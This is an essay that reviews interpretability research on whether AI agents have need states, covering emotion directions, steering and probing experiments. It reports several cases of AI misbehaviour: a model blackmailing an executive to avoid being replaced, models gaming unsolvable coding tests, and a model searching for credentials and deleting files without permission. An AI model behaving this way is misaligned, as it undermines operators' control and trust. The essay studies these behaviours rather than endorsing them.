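*From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes external memory that holds an agent's high-level goals so that the agent doesn't drift from them during a long task. If such an agent restarts, finds the note "battery low" in its memory and begins turning down distant jobs, its need state seems to have survived the reset.

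One view is that the note is only a record. Someone who writes "eat lunch" on a card and falls asleep hasn't stored any hunger on the card. Another view is that this standard is too strict, because neuropeptide Y also produces hunger only in a brain with cells that respond to it. By the same reasoning, the note and the agent that reads it might together form a need state.

Both views can be right. The note alone is a tracked quantity, but the agent may enter a need state when it reads the note. Whether it does depends on what it does next. The note's wording can make this hard to judge, because an agent that reads "Battery critical, charge at once!" and heads for the charger may just be following an instruction it left for itself.

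The experimenter can separate the fact from the wording. With a battery swap guaranteed, the experimenter clears everything except one note, covers the gauge and offers the two jobs at the sorting bench. The note gives the charge as 12 or 88 out of 100, either plainly or with "URGENT" in front. With invented figures, the share of choices that go to the worse-paid job might be:

| | Plain, 12 | Plain, 88 | Urgent, 12 | Urgent, 88 |
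|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need state | 30% | 5% | 33% | 7% |
| Response to the wording | 6% | 5% | 28% | 27% |
| Tracking planner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the first robot, the number accounts for about 25 percentage points and the word for 2 or 3. For the second, it is the other way round. The plain note with a reading of 12 is the important column, because only the fact can affect the result there.

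Even a plain note contains the word "battery", which may evoke stories in the model's training data about machines running down. A stricter note could read "Cell 4: 12", with a manual explaining that Cell 4 is the battery and 100 is full. In another run, the manual would describe Cell 4 as a part the robot no longer uses. If the robot's choices shift just as much in both runs, it is reacting to a low number. Finally, the experimenter should uncover the gauge and let it show a full battery, which should end a need state even though the old note still reads 12.

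Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted a written state into prompts to make models' decisions consistent across calls. Some models became almost perfectly consistent, while others remained very unstable. If the robot ignores its note, the experimenter should first check whether it uses notes at all, for example by leaving it one about which job pays better.

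### Agents with a memory and no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each as agents with a lasting memory. Each of the 18 runs had ten cycles, and each cycle began with a prompt saying that the agent had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could write, search and delete notes in a database and send messages to a human operator.

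The agents fell into three groups. Seven started projects. One of these agents designed an algorithm based on ant trails, coded it and checked it for bugs over several cycles. Four agents ran experiments on themselves, and the other seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were in the project group, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 were in the philosophy group.

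Working on one project for several cycles is a kind of persistence, but it's hard to tell what caused it. At each new cycle, the agents received their complete history of messages and thoughts as well as the database, so a project could continue without any useful notes. Separate runs of the same model shared no history, so the similarity between them must come from the weights, prompt and settings they had in common. Szeider thinks training data is the most plausible source.

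The runs may also have been more alike because all six models ran at a low temperature, between 0 and 0.2, which makes the output less random. But Grok 4 ran at zero and its three runs still fell into three different groups, so low temperature can't be the whole explanation.

None of this is evidence for a need state, since Szeider never varied whether the agents were short of something. The operator told one Opus agent that their exchange would have to end some day, and the agent wrote that this "adds urgency and poignancy". But this came near the end of its run, and there was no comparison run in which the exchange had no end. None of the 18 agents tried to continue beyond its session, asked for more capabilities or complained about its interrupted existence. This is weak evidence against a general drive to keep going, at least in these 2025 models, although the agents had few means of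 acting on one.

The set-up would make a good persistence test with a few changes. The experimenter could limit how much each agent may write to its database, use up most of the allowance in the first five cycles, and then delete the history, leaving only the notes. In the sixth cycle, the agent would get a short job that requires no writing. If agents with little allowance left handled that job differently from agents with plenty, and stopped doing so once the experimenter restored the allowance, a state would have survived both the reset and the change of task.

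## How can a need state be told from a reading inside a trained network?

Researchers can read and change every number inside a trained network, which they can't do with a rat's brain. They still have to work out what a result proves, because many results would be the same whether an agent has a need state or merely tracks the quantity. The table compares three delivery robots: one that only logs its battery level, a tracking planner, and one with a need state.

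| Finding inside the network | Only logs the level | Tracking planner | Need state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the battery level | yes | yes | yes |
| Clamping or steering the variable changes what the robot does | no | yes | yes |
| Several causes of low charge act through the variable on several behaviours | no | yes | yes |
| The variable changes choices that charge cannot affect | no | no | yes |
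| Removing the variable ends those changes, and the robot still reports its level correctly | no | no | yes |

The finding about several causes and several behaviours extends Neal Miller's argument about thirst to a network, but it doesn't rule out the planner.

### Finding a plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of how to get from a probe to a claim about what guides an agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent has no explicit model of the game, and it was unclear whether it planned.

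The researchers guessed that a planning agent would represent, for each square, the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. They trained a probe to predict this from the 32 activations that a layer of the network holds for the square. For each possible answer *k*, the probe computes a score

*l*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **g**

where **g** is the activations and **w**ₖ is a direction that the probe learns. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. A similar probe predicted the agent's own path.

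A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't computed the quantity being probed, because the probe may compute it from information about the board. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of internal computation. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those rounds, as they would if the agent was refining a plan.

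To check that the agent acted on the plan, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction leading down the long route to the square where it began:

**g**′ = **g** + **w**ₖ

This raises the score for answer *k* by **w**ₖ · **w**ₖ. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

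| Route to change | Layer | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In most of these comparisons, random directions made the agent take the long way about 30 per cent of the time. Without that control, the researchers would have attributed to the plan an effect that any disturbance of that size can produce. The agent also had to solve the level, so disturbances that simply broke the agent didn't count.

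The check against raw inputs is less useful for battery level. If the gauge is one of the network's inputs, a probe can read the level perfectly from the inputs or from almost any layer that retains it. Finding the level in the activations therefore shows very little, and the evidence has to come from changing it there and observing the effect.

### Foragers with a false reading

Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025) made such a change in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*. They simulated foragers that move around a plane collecting food, each controlled by a recurrent network of 40 units. A forager detects nearby foragers and food along nine lines of sight, and its network also receives the size of its own food store, which moving uses up. An evolutionary procedure favoured networks whose foragers had the most food left after 5,000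 steps.

When the researchers removed all the food patches, the foragers gathered together. In training, another forager had often been a sign of food nearby. The foragers gathered faster and more tightly when the researchers kept their stores low.

The researchers then found two units in the network that followed the size of the store. They placed a free forager at a distance of 50 from one that couldn't move, and clamped the two units at their normal values for when the store is down to 10.

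| Actual food store | Step of arrival, units free | Step of arrival, units clamped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,411 | 86 |
| 25 | 3,192 | 507 |
| 30 | 8,476 | 627 |
| 35 | not within 10,000 | 709 |

The network clearly uses these units, since a false low reading makes the forager reach its neighbour much sooner. But a tracking planner with a gauge stuck near empty would also look for food sooner, and this agent looked for food by approaching a neighbour. The test contained no food, so the approach achieved nothing, but nothing in the forager's training had taught it that neighbours could be useless.

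The evolutionary procedure also rewarded foragers for the size of their food store, so the level was always relevant to their objective. A test for a need state would have to give the foragers a second task unrelated to food and check whether clamping the same two units changed how they did it.

The table also suggests that the two units don't carry the whole effect. If they did, the clamped foragers would have arrived at about the same time whatever their stores held, but they took 86 steps with a store of 20 and 709 with a store of 35. The true level must still have affected their movements through other units. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that the size of the effect varies between training runs. Clamping two other units as a control, like the random directions in Sokoban, would show how much of the change in timing was specific to the store.

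### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues looked at a much wider range of behaviour. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character experienced that emotion. They fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. The direction for emotion *e* is

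**v**ₑ = **ā**ₑ − **ā**

where **ā**ₑ is the average over stories about that emotion and **ā** is the average over all the emotions. They then removed the parts of each direction that matched the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

The directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned having taken the painkiller Tylenol, and versions of the message differed only in the dose. As the dose rose to a life-threatening amount, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active. A direction that registered a shrinking budget would also have to respond to a number.

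To study preferences, the researchers asked the model to choose between two activities at a time, covering every pairing of 64 activities in both orders, 4,032 choices in all. They converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" direction tended to score low.

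The researchers then steered the model as it read half of the activities. Steering towards "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with a rival would win 77 per cent of their comparisons after the rise and 15 per cent after the fall. Across 35 directions, the better a direction had predicted the model's preferences without steering, the more steering along it changed them.

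This is strong evidence that the model uses the directions, but the steering applied only to the words describing certain options. In Roy Wise's terms, it changed the cue and not the state. It was like making one food smell better, whereas hunger changes how an animal responds to all the food available. Steering the model only before it read any of the options would be closer to a test of a state.

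The "desperate" direction is the best candidate for a need state because it responds to shortages. In one long coding session, Sofroniew and colleagues saw it become active when the model detected how fast it was using up its token budget. Cognition observed context anxiety in the same model, Sonnet 4.5, but one session can't establish that this direction makes the model hurry. The direction might equally have been active because the model was describing a difficult situation.

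Two other situations in the study give better evidence about what the direction does. In the first, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The "desperate" direction became active while the model read other people's anxious emails, and again while it wrote its own reply. The activity peaked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine email.

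An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs of scenarios like this one, though the released model rarely does. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the same figures but attributes the 72 per cent to raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. A moderate push towards anger increased blackmail, but under a strong push the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

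The other situation was a set of programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" direction grew more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a solution that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" made such cheating more common, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Because the model still had no program that worked in general, the fall at the end is closer to the charging light that comes on when no current flows than to satiation.

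Several kinds of trouble activate the direction, and the direction changes several kinds of behaviour. Miller looked for this pattern, but here the causes aren't shortages of any one thing. The direction also responds to a user who has lost a job and received an eviction notice. That makes it more like general urgency than hunger, which makes an animal seek food in particular. To count as a need for tokens, a state would have to make the model save tokens or look for more when they ran short, but not when a test failed.

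Both behaviours also served the objective at hand, since blackmail might stop the replacement and cheating did pass the tests. The supposed shortage affected the chance of success in both cases, so neither behaviour rules out a planner that takes bigger risks when its honest options run out.

The directions are also local, meaning they follow whichever emotion matters most for the current text. While Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to Claude's own when the story ends. Earlier text still has some influence on them. When a user described an anniversary party in identical words after saying that the marriage had lately been either hard or good, a difference persisted in the later layers throughout the description. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the network's activity, though a state the model recomputes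 from the transcript could still be a need state.

Goldenberg and Gross object that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong, though the researchers who use it don't claim that the model feels anything. An emotion such as fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation for a while. Goldenberg and Gross think these directions only alter the model's output, as any other feature of the context does. They point out that every pass through the network has the same fixed structure.

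They are right to demand a sustained change across many processes, which is close to the breadth that a need state requires. Their argument from fixed structure is weaker. The sequence of calculations in a transformer is fixed, but how strongly the model attends to each earlier token depends on its activations, so a direction in those activations could in principle change what the model attends to. Hunger doesn't require new wiring in the brain either. Researchers could measure whether steering towards "desperate" narrows the model's attention to particular parts of a prompt, such as lines that mention a deadline.

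### Newer and smaller models

Anthropic repeated some of this work on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, and reported the results in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. "Desperate" again rose after repeated failure. In one session, a tool the model needed returned nothing, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. "Frustrated" peaked during the early attempts, "desperate" rose gradually, and "sorry" rose near the end, as the model drafted its apology.

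In another session, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose as the attempts failed, dropped when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem, and jumped again when it briefly doubted that this would work. The reading therefore seems to depend on the model's expectation of success, much as the predicted deficit in mice depends on an expected meal.

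The steering results were less consistent with the earlier study. The researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and cut each session off just before the destructive action. They then had an early version of the model continue each session many times. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration and paranoia made them less common. The researchers think positive emotions make the model act at once and negative ones make it deliberate first.

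In Sonnet 4.5, calm had reduced blackmail and cheating. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, behaviours and exact directions all differ, but they do show that a direction's effect in one situation is a poor guide to its effect in another. Hunger can also make an animal bolder in one place and more patient in another, but in both places the animal is trying to get food. A researcher who wants to call a direction a need state should be able to name the resource that all its effects help to obtain or conserve.

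Jeong's study covers nine small open models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Steering changed the target emotion as expected in all of them, and a separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in the text in 37 of 40 cases. The extraction method transferred less well. In Claude, opposite emotions such as joy and sadness have opposing directions, but in the small models even the directions for "happy" and "sad" pointed partly the same way.

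### Other explanations for what a direction does

A language model can represent hunger without having anything that works like hunger. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models have learned concepts of hunger and fatigue from human writing, just as they learned emotions. Anthropic warns that the emotion probes respond to any character in the text, with no separate code for the assistant. A "hunger" direction would therefore probably be active when a model writes about a starving sailor. Similarly, a direction that becomes active when tokens run low may represent a familiar story about a machine running out of time.

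Showing the model another agent's budget is a useful control here too, especially if the experimenter drains the two budgets at different times in one session. A need state should follow the model's own budget. The experimenter also has to keep the framing constant. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a LessWrong post, the emotion probes in Claude Mythos 5 showed more joy and less fear when a question began with a statement that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team.

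Strong steering can also disrupt a network's normal processing. Jeong measured this using perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Making the steering ten times stronger raised perplexity from 15 to 1,870 in one version of Llama 3.2, and its text became incoherent. In one version of Gemma 3, perplexity fell from 61 to 20 because the model began to repeat itself, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee normal text.

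Strong steering can even reverse a feature's effect while the text still reads well. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Steering it away from a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it drop the search and continue the task by ordinary means. Steering it strongly towards the same feature also stopped the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Someone who had tried only the strong steering would have concluded that the feature restrains the model.

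The experimenter should add the candidate direction at several strengths, staying mostly within the range that the network produces by itself. If the value along that direction is 2 when the battery is full and 5 when it is nearly empty, adding up to 3 on a full battery imitates a shortage, but adding 30 puts the network into a condition it never reaches by itself. The experimenter should also repeat every test with random directions of the same size.

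The hardest confound to remove is wording. The "desperate" direction raises the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". Once a model has written that a matter is urgent, that text becomes part of its input and may itself lead to hurried behaviour. The direction would then change behaviour only through the words the model writes. Some of the cheating results are evidence against this explanation, because steering towards "desperate" increased cheating even when the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A stricter test is to make the model answer with a single letter before it writes anything else, as in the experiment on preferences.

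### Removing the candidate state

Adding a state to a network shows what effects the state can have, but removing it could also separate a need state from knowledge of the level. With the need state removed, an agent whose battery is nearly empty should no longer seek charge in any context, and should otherwise choose as it does on a full battery, but it should still report the low charge correctly.

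Take a delivery robot controlled by a neural network. The experimenter first trains a probe to read the battery level, which gives a direction **b** of length 1. Next, the experimenter looks for a candidate direction **c** that predicts the robot's choices at the sorting bench, where charge makes no difference to any job. The two directions may overlap, and removing **c** would then also disturb the robot's reading of its level. Subtracting the overlap prevents this:

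**d** = **c** − (**c** · **b**) **b**

The experimenter rescales **d** to length 1. At every step, the robot's activations **a** give a reading *r* = **a** · **d**. If *m* is the average reading on a full battery, the experimenter replaces the activations with

**a**′ = **a** + (*m* − *r*) **d**

The new reading is always *m*, and the level reading **a** · **b** does not change. Using *m* is safer than using zero because the network may never produce zero.

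The robot then faces four situations, with a battery swap guaranteed in all of them. It chooses between two jobs at the bench, it has the chance to make a pointless detour to the charger, it reports its battery level, and it gets an order to collect a parcel that happens to be at the charger. With invented figures, a clear result would look like this:

| Battery and direction removed | Takes the worse-paid job | Makes the pointless detour | Reports its level correctly | Collects the parcel |
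|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, none | 5% | 1% | 98% | 97% |
| Nearly empty, none | 30% | 40% | 98% | 97% |
| Nearly empty, a random one | 29% | 41% | 98% | 96% |
| Nearly empty, the candidate | 5% | 1% | 98% | 97% |

If the robot instead can no longer report its charge level, the experimenter has removed the reading along with whatever used it. If the detours stop but the robot still takes the worse-paid job, the candidate was probably a plan to visit the charger. If the robot can't collect the parcel, it can no longer get to the charger.

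The experimenter should then withdraw the guarantee of a battery swap, so that the robot needs charge to finish its deliveries. If it lets itself run flat while correctly reporting that its battery is nearly empty, the removed state was its only reason to charge. If it goes to the charger, it can also plan to charge without that state, as someone who has lost their appetite through illness may still eat because they know they should. The changes at the bench would still be evidence of a need state, but one that shares control of the robot with a planner.

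If the behaviour survived the removal, the result would be harder to interpret, because networks often carry the same information in several places, as the foragers with two clamped units seem to have done. The experimenter can train a new probe to see whether anything left in the activations still predicts the choices at the bench, and remove that too. It's also possible that nothing remains of **d** after the subtraction, because the network uses a single direction both to represent the level and to act on it. This experiment couldn't then separate the two, and the evidence for a need state would have to come from steering along that direction and watching the choices at the bench.

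The experimenter can also reverse the test by adding **d** when the battery is full. The robot should then start taking worse-paid jobs and making pointless detours while still reporting a full battery. Similarly, mice with artificially induced hunger sought food while activity in their insula still matched that of a sated animal.

For a language model, the resource could be its remaining tokens, but a correct report would mean less because the model can copy the number from its prompt. The experimenter should ask something that requires using the number, such as whether a 500-token answer would still fit. The model should also still be able to write a convincing story about somebody running out of something. If it can't, the experimenter has removed a concept that the model applies to everyone, and the change in its own choices may be a side effect. Outside researchers could try this on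 an open model such as Google's Gemma4-31B. The *Gemotions* project has already repeated the extraction of all 171 emotion directions on that model, so the "desperate" direction would be a convenient first candidate.

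## Which current agent architectures could pass the tests in principle?

A trained agent may lack a need state even though its design allows one. Each design therefore raises three separate questions: whether it could hold such a state, whether its training would tend to produce one, and whether anybody has found one.

Most designs could have a need state, because it takes very little machinery. A network that receives the battery level and when each job pays can make a robot more impatient as its charge runs down, whether it is choosing between parcels, customers or sorting jobs. Current designs differ more in what information they store over time, and therefore in whether the state would last while the battery is low and end once it is full.

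In the table, "yes" means that some version of the design could pass, even if ordinary training would be unlikely to produce that version.

| Design | Unrelated contexts | Satiation and reversal | Competition | Persistence | Internal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy with the level as an input | yes | yes | yes | only with the gauge in view | yes |
| Recurrent policy | yes | yes | yes | until a reset clears it | yes |
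| Language model in one conversation | yes | doubtful | yes | until the conversation ends | yes |
| Language-model agent with a budget display and notes | yes | doubtful | yes | through its notes | doubtful |
| Agent with a hand-built need module | depends on the wiring | yes | yes | if the module saves its number | yes |
| Model whose weights change in use | yes | doubtful | yes | yes | doubtful |

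### Reasons for the doubtful entries

Any policy that has access to the battery level can pass the competition test, since it can give up more for charge as the level drops. In the test of unrelated contexts, only hand-built modules are in doubt. A module that only sends the robot to the charger below 15 per cent can't affect how it behaves at the sorting bench, but a module that alters every choice can.

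The satiation test is easiest for the memoryless policy, because once the gauge reads full, nothing in the network still records the shortage. A language model has to discount old lines in its context about a low budget, and an agent that keeps notes may also reread an outdated warning.

Such agents can also react late. In one experiment in *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), a robot run by a language model had to inspect three distant points while its simulated battery drained quickly. The software checked for a low battery only between actions, so the robot could keep driving away from its shelter after the charge had dropped below the threshold. An experimenter who recharges such a robot should let it finish its current action and check its battery level before deciding it has failed the satiation test.

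If an agent's weights change during use, a shortage can alter them in ways that outlast it. Recharging the battery doesn't change the weights back, so the agent has to relearn its old choices. The effect may therefore look more like lasting learning than hunger.

The internal test is hard to run on an agent with notes because the level is recorded in several places. If a researcher steers the network towards "nearly empty" for one call, the next call starts from a display and a note that both show the true level. The researcher therefore has to alter the display, the note and the activations, separately and together. If the agent's weights change in use, there may be no single variable to clamp. Restoring weights saved before the shortage would remove its effect, but also everything else the agent has learned since.

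### When the battery does the remembering

Metoyer's agents, which could reset their own needs, are close to the memoryless case. Their small network received the current need levels and a view of the grid, and had no recurrent memory of earlier steps.

A policy like this chooses an action from what it observes now, *o*ₜ, and the current level, *b*ₜ. It could still pass three tests that unfold over time, because the battery stores the level and the network only reads it. In the satiation test, the robot's choices change as the battery fills and drains. In the competition test, the robot gives up more for charge as the battery runs down over a day. In the persistence test, a technician removes the warning light, but the behaviour continues because the gauge still shows 12 per cent. It would continue even after a restart.

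One objection is that this makes the robot no better than one that responds to a warning light. Covering the gauge would show how much the robot depends on it. If the covered gauge sends a zero, the robot will act as if its battery were nearly flat, and if it sends the last reading, the memory is in the gauge. In both cases, the network itself stores no record of the battery's charge.

A memoryless robot would have to rebuild any need state at every step. This is a real limit, but it doesn't rule one out, because thirst also seems to depend on constant signals from the blood, and a working gauge, unlike a warning light, tracks a shortage for as long as it lasts. A memoryless robot that passes the other tests could therefore have a need state.

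A real battery stays low when the software restarts, but simulations often remove this external memory as well. The needs in Metoyer's simulation were reset to 0.5 at the start of every episode, so no information about a shortage could carry over from the previous one, even though the agent could observe all the levels.

### Battery shortfall plus time pressure

Designers can also write a need into an agent by hand. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, simulated four agents that search a building for a hidden radio transmitter. Each has a motivational signal

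*M* = 0.4 × (1 − *b*) + 0.4 × *τ*

where *b* is the share of battery left and *τ* is the share of the mission time used up. With 20 per cent charge and three-quarters of the time gone, *M* is 0.32 + 0.30, or 0.62.

When the agent learns from a step, the signal reduces the reward by 0.6 × *M*, which is 0.37 when *M* is 0.62. The signal also makes choices less random by dividing a "temperature" setting by 1 + *M*. If one move scores 0.5 higher than the only alternative and the temperature starts at 1.2, as it did early in training, the agent takes the better move about 60 per cent of the time when *M* is 0 and about 66 per cent when *M* is 0.62.

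Averaged over 40 simulations, agents with the signal needed fewer episodes to become efficient in every version of the learning system that the researchers compared. By the end of 1,200 training episodes, agents took direct routes with or without it. A penalty that grows during a mission punishes delay, so it could speed up learning even if it had nothing to do with the battery. A control with the same average penalty but a randomly chosen battery reading would show whether the link to the battery helps.

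As built, this agent is a poor candidate for having a need state. The values it learns depend on its position and its possible moves, but not on its charge. Two agents with the same learned values, standing on the same square, would rank the moves identically even if one had a nearly empty battery and the other a full one. A low battery would only make the agent follow that ranking more strictly. This would also affect unrelated choices, but it would push the agent towards whatever it already preferred rather than towards charging.

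The signal also doesn't show whether the agent is short of charge or short of time. *M* is 0.30 both for an agent that starts a mission with a quarter of its charge and for one with a full battery and a quarter of its time left. Efficient behaviour can only slow the signal's rise, because the agent can't regain time during a mission, and Shan and colleagues describe no charger. They nevertheless describe the signal as part of a feedback loop in which efficient behaviour lowers it.

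The agents also show how learning can carry the effects of a shortage forward. Their battery and clock reset after each mission, but their learned values remain. Late in training, each new experience corrects 9 per cent of the error in a value. If low charge has reduced the value of a move from one square, and later experience pushes that value back up, about half of the drop remains after seven more updates, whether or not the battery is full.

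### Two needs in competition

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, built simulated animals with needs for energy and company. The strength of each urge is

urge = (set point − current level) × (1 + *c*)

where *c* is how available the food or companion appears to be, and the stronger urge wins. The "1 +" matters because, unlike in Roy Wise's proposal, a hungry animal still has an urge when no food is in sight.

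The equation produces both competition between urges and satiation. For example, suppose an animal has an energy level of 0.3 with a set point of 0.7, and a social level of 0.5 with a set point of 0.8. If *c* is 0.1 for food and 0.5 for a companion, the urges are 0.44 and 0.45, so the animal seeks company. If its energy then drops to 0.2, the urge to eat rises to 0.55, so it eats. A meal adds 0.25 to its energy, which cuts that urge to about 0.28, and the animal returns to its companion.

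Khan's animals also have a stress signal that rises when their levels are off target and resources look scarce. When the signal exceeds a threshold, an animal may attack a lower-ranked companion instead of grooming it. A shortage of energy can thus change how an animal treats others, which is the kind of influence the unrelated-contexts test is meant to detect. But the signal also responds to loneliness, so it isn't specific to one need.

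In some versions, rising stress lowers the energy set point. A rise of 0.1 in the stress signal can lower the set point from 0.7 to 0.5. An animal with an energy level of 0.5 then has no shortfall relative to its set point, though it hasn't eaten. Khan found that animals with adjustable set points generally survived better than those with fixed ones, so lowering the set point may help an animal get through hard times. But an experimenter who watched only the urge to eat would mistake the lowered set point for satiation.

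### Desires written into a prompt

*Simulating Human-Like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), first released in December 2024, describes D2A, an early example that uses a language model. The model plays Alice, a woman in a four-room house. Software outside the model keeps 11 desire scores, each from 0 to 10, including satiety, wakefulness and social connection. At every step, each score has some chance of dropping by 1.

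The model turns the scores into sentences, so a satiety of 2 becomes "nearly starved". It then proposes three activities, predicts how Alice would feel after each, and picks the one that best satisfies her desires. If she cooks and eats a meal, the model might raise her satiety from 2 to 8.

Wang and colleagues compared D2A with three other language-model agents. They kept the same scores for all four agents but showed them only to D2A. When the scores started at random values, D2A reduced Alice's total shortfall much more over eight steps than the others did. When every score started at 5, it had no significant advantage over 12 steps, probably because almost any activity helped. D2A's scores influenced its choices, while the hidden scores were tracked without affecting behaviour. The agents also planned in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the scores.

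Changing one part of D2A at a time gives better evidence. Without the sentences, the agent satisfied its desires more slowly. Adding a plan for the next few hours also made it slightly worse, perhaps because it stuck to the plan while its desires changed. However, Wang and colleagues reported no measure of variation for that comparison.

In D2A, scores fall, prompt some activity and recover, as a need does. But the prompt makes satisfying Alice's desires the model's objective, so the model has no separate job that it could neglect for food. Alice also has no bodily state apart from the satiety score. To run the internal test, an experimenter would first have to add a separate record of her energy, so that the score could be wrong.

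Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) object in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* that D2A's desires are "text-prompted rather than grounded in persistent need deficits". This is only partly fair, because the desire scores persist outside the model from one step to the next, although the link from a score to a choice does depend on text.

Their own proposal makes more of that link explicit. An agent would have needs such as competence and affiliation, and the gap between each need and its target would produce an urge. Together, the urges would set general qualities such as arousal and focus before the agent assessed its situation. A shortage could then affect choices far from its source, as the unrelated-contexts test requires. Their paper describes a design, so we don't yet know whether an agent built this way would pass.

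*Testing Behavioral Theories of Motivation in Atari Agents*, a 2026 project, adds mechanisms from several theories of motivation to a program that learns video games by trial and error, to see how each theory changes exploration and responses to cues, regardless of the score. Full results aren't available yet. Because the mechanisms act on the program's decisions, it would be useful to switch one off after training, leave the learned values unchanged, and see which choices change.

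### Is a wired-in number a need state?

One view is that a number a designer has connected to behaviour is only a tracked quantity with a fixed use. A thermostat has such a number, and nobody thinks it needs warmth. If a designer programs a robot to turn down distant jobs below 20 per cent charge, a test that shows it doing so confirms only that the code works as written, and provides no evidence about motivation.

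The reply is that natural selection also wired hunger to behaviour, and that a need state is defined by what it does. This is right about origins, but it doesn't make every number wired to behaviour a need state. *Neural networks with motivation* (2019) describes a motivation setting that someone outside the agent controls and that stays constant for a whole episode. This setting can't rise with a shortfall, so it isn't a need state, however strongly it affects behaviour.

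For numbers that do follow a shortfall, the best evidence comes from choices the designer didn't foresee. The experimenter can give the finished agent a task invented afterwards, in which charge makes no difference. A rule about distant jobs won't apply there, but the sentence "nearly starved" might still affect what the agent does, because a language model can connect it with choices nobody listed. If the agent's choices shift with the shortage and return to normal once it is relieved, the number works as a need state, even though the designer put it there.

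### What training favours and what researchers have found

In designs without a hand-built module, the need state would have to come from training. Training rewards behaviour, so it can't separate two motives that produce the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this point about AI in general. A system that wants reward for its own sake and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could both do well in the same training.

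A tracking planner and a robot with a need state may score equally well when a low battery is dangerous. Their scores can differ only when charge doesn't matter. Suppose that in those cases a low battery makes the robot with a need state choose a less valuable job 30 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, and that job is worth 0.1 of a delivery less. The robot then loses an average of 0.025 of a delivery per choice. If charge doesn't matter in one choice in a hundred, the average loss across all choices is 0.00025, and training may never remove the need state. If it doesn't matter in half of them, the loss is fifty times larger. Whether a need state survives training could therefore depend more on the mix of tasks than on the architecture.

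| Design | When training might produce a need state | Closest finding so far |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | when the level nearly always mattered | agents that learned from relief of their needs |
| Recurrent policy | the same, especially if the gauge was often hidden | foragers that moved sooner under a false low reading |
| Language model in one conversation | if it imitates human writing about scarcity | hurrying when it seems to be short of tokens |
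| Language-model agent with notes | the same | agents that settled down once energy was abundant |
| Hand-built module | the designer decides | effects that the designer specified |
| Weights that change in use | more likely to produce a lasting habit | learned values that survive a reset |

None of these findings passes all the tests, but researchers do have good tools for examining recurrent policies. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes how methods from neuroscience revealed behaviour in trained foraging agents that resembles that of insects and rodents. The same methods could show whether a low food store changes how such an agent handles a task that doesn't involve food.

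Language models clearly have internal states that affect their behaviour, as a need state must. In *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025), the physicist Gautam Reddy notes that these states develop without being designed and have identifiable effects, and asks what this might teach biologists about internal states such as an animal's drives. But a state can affect behaviour without following a shortage, so these states may not be needs.

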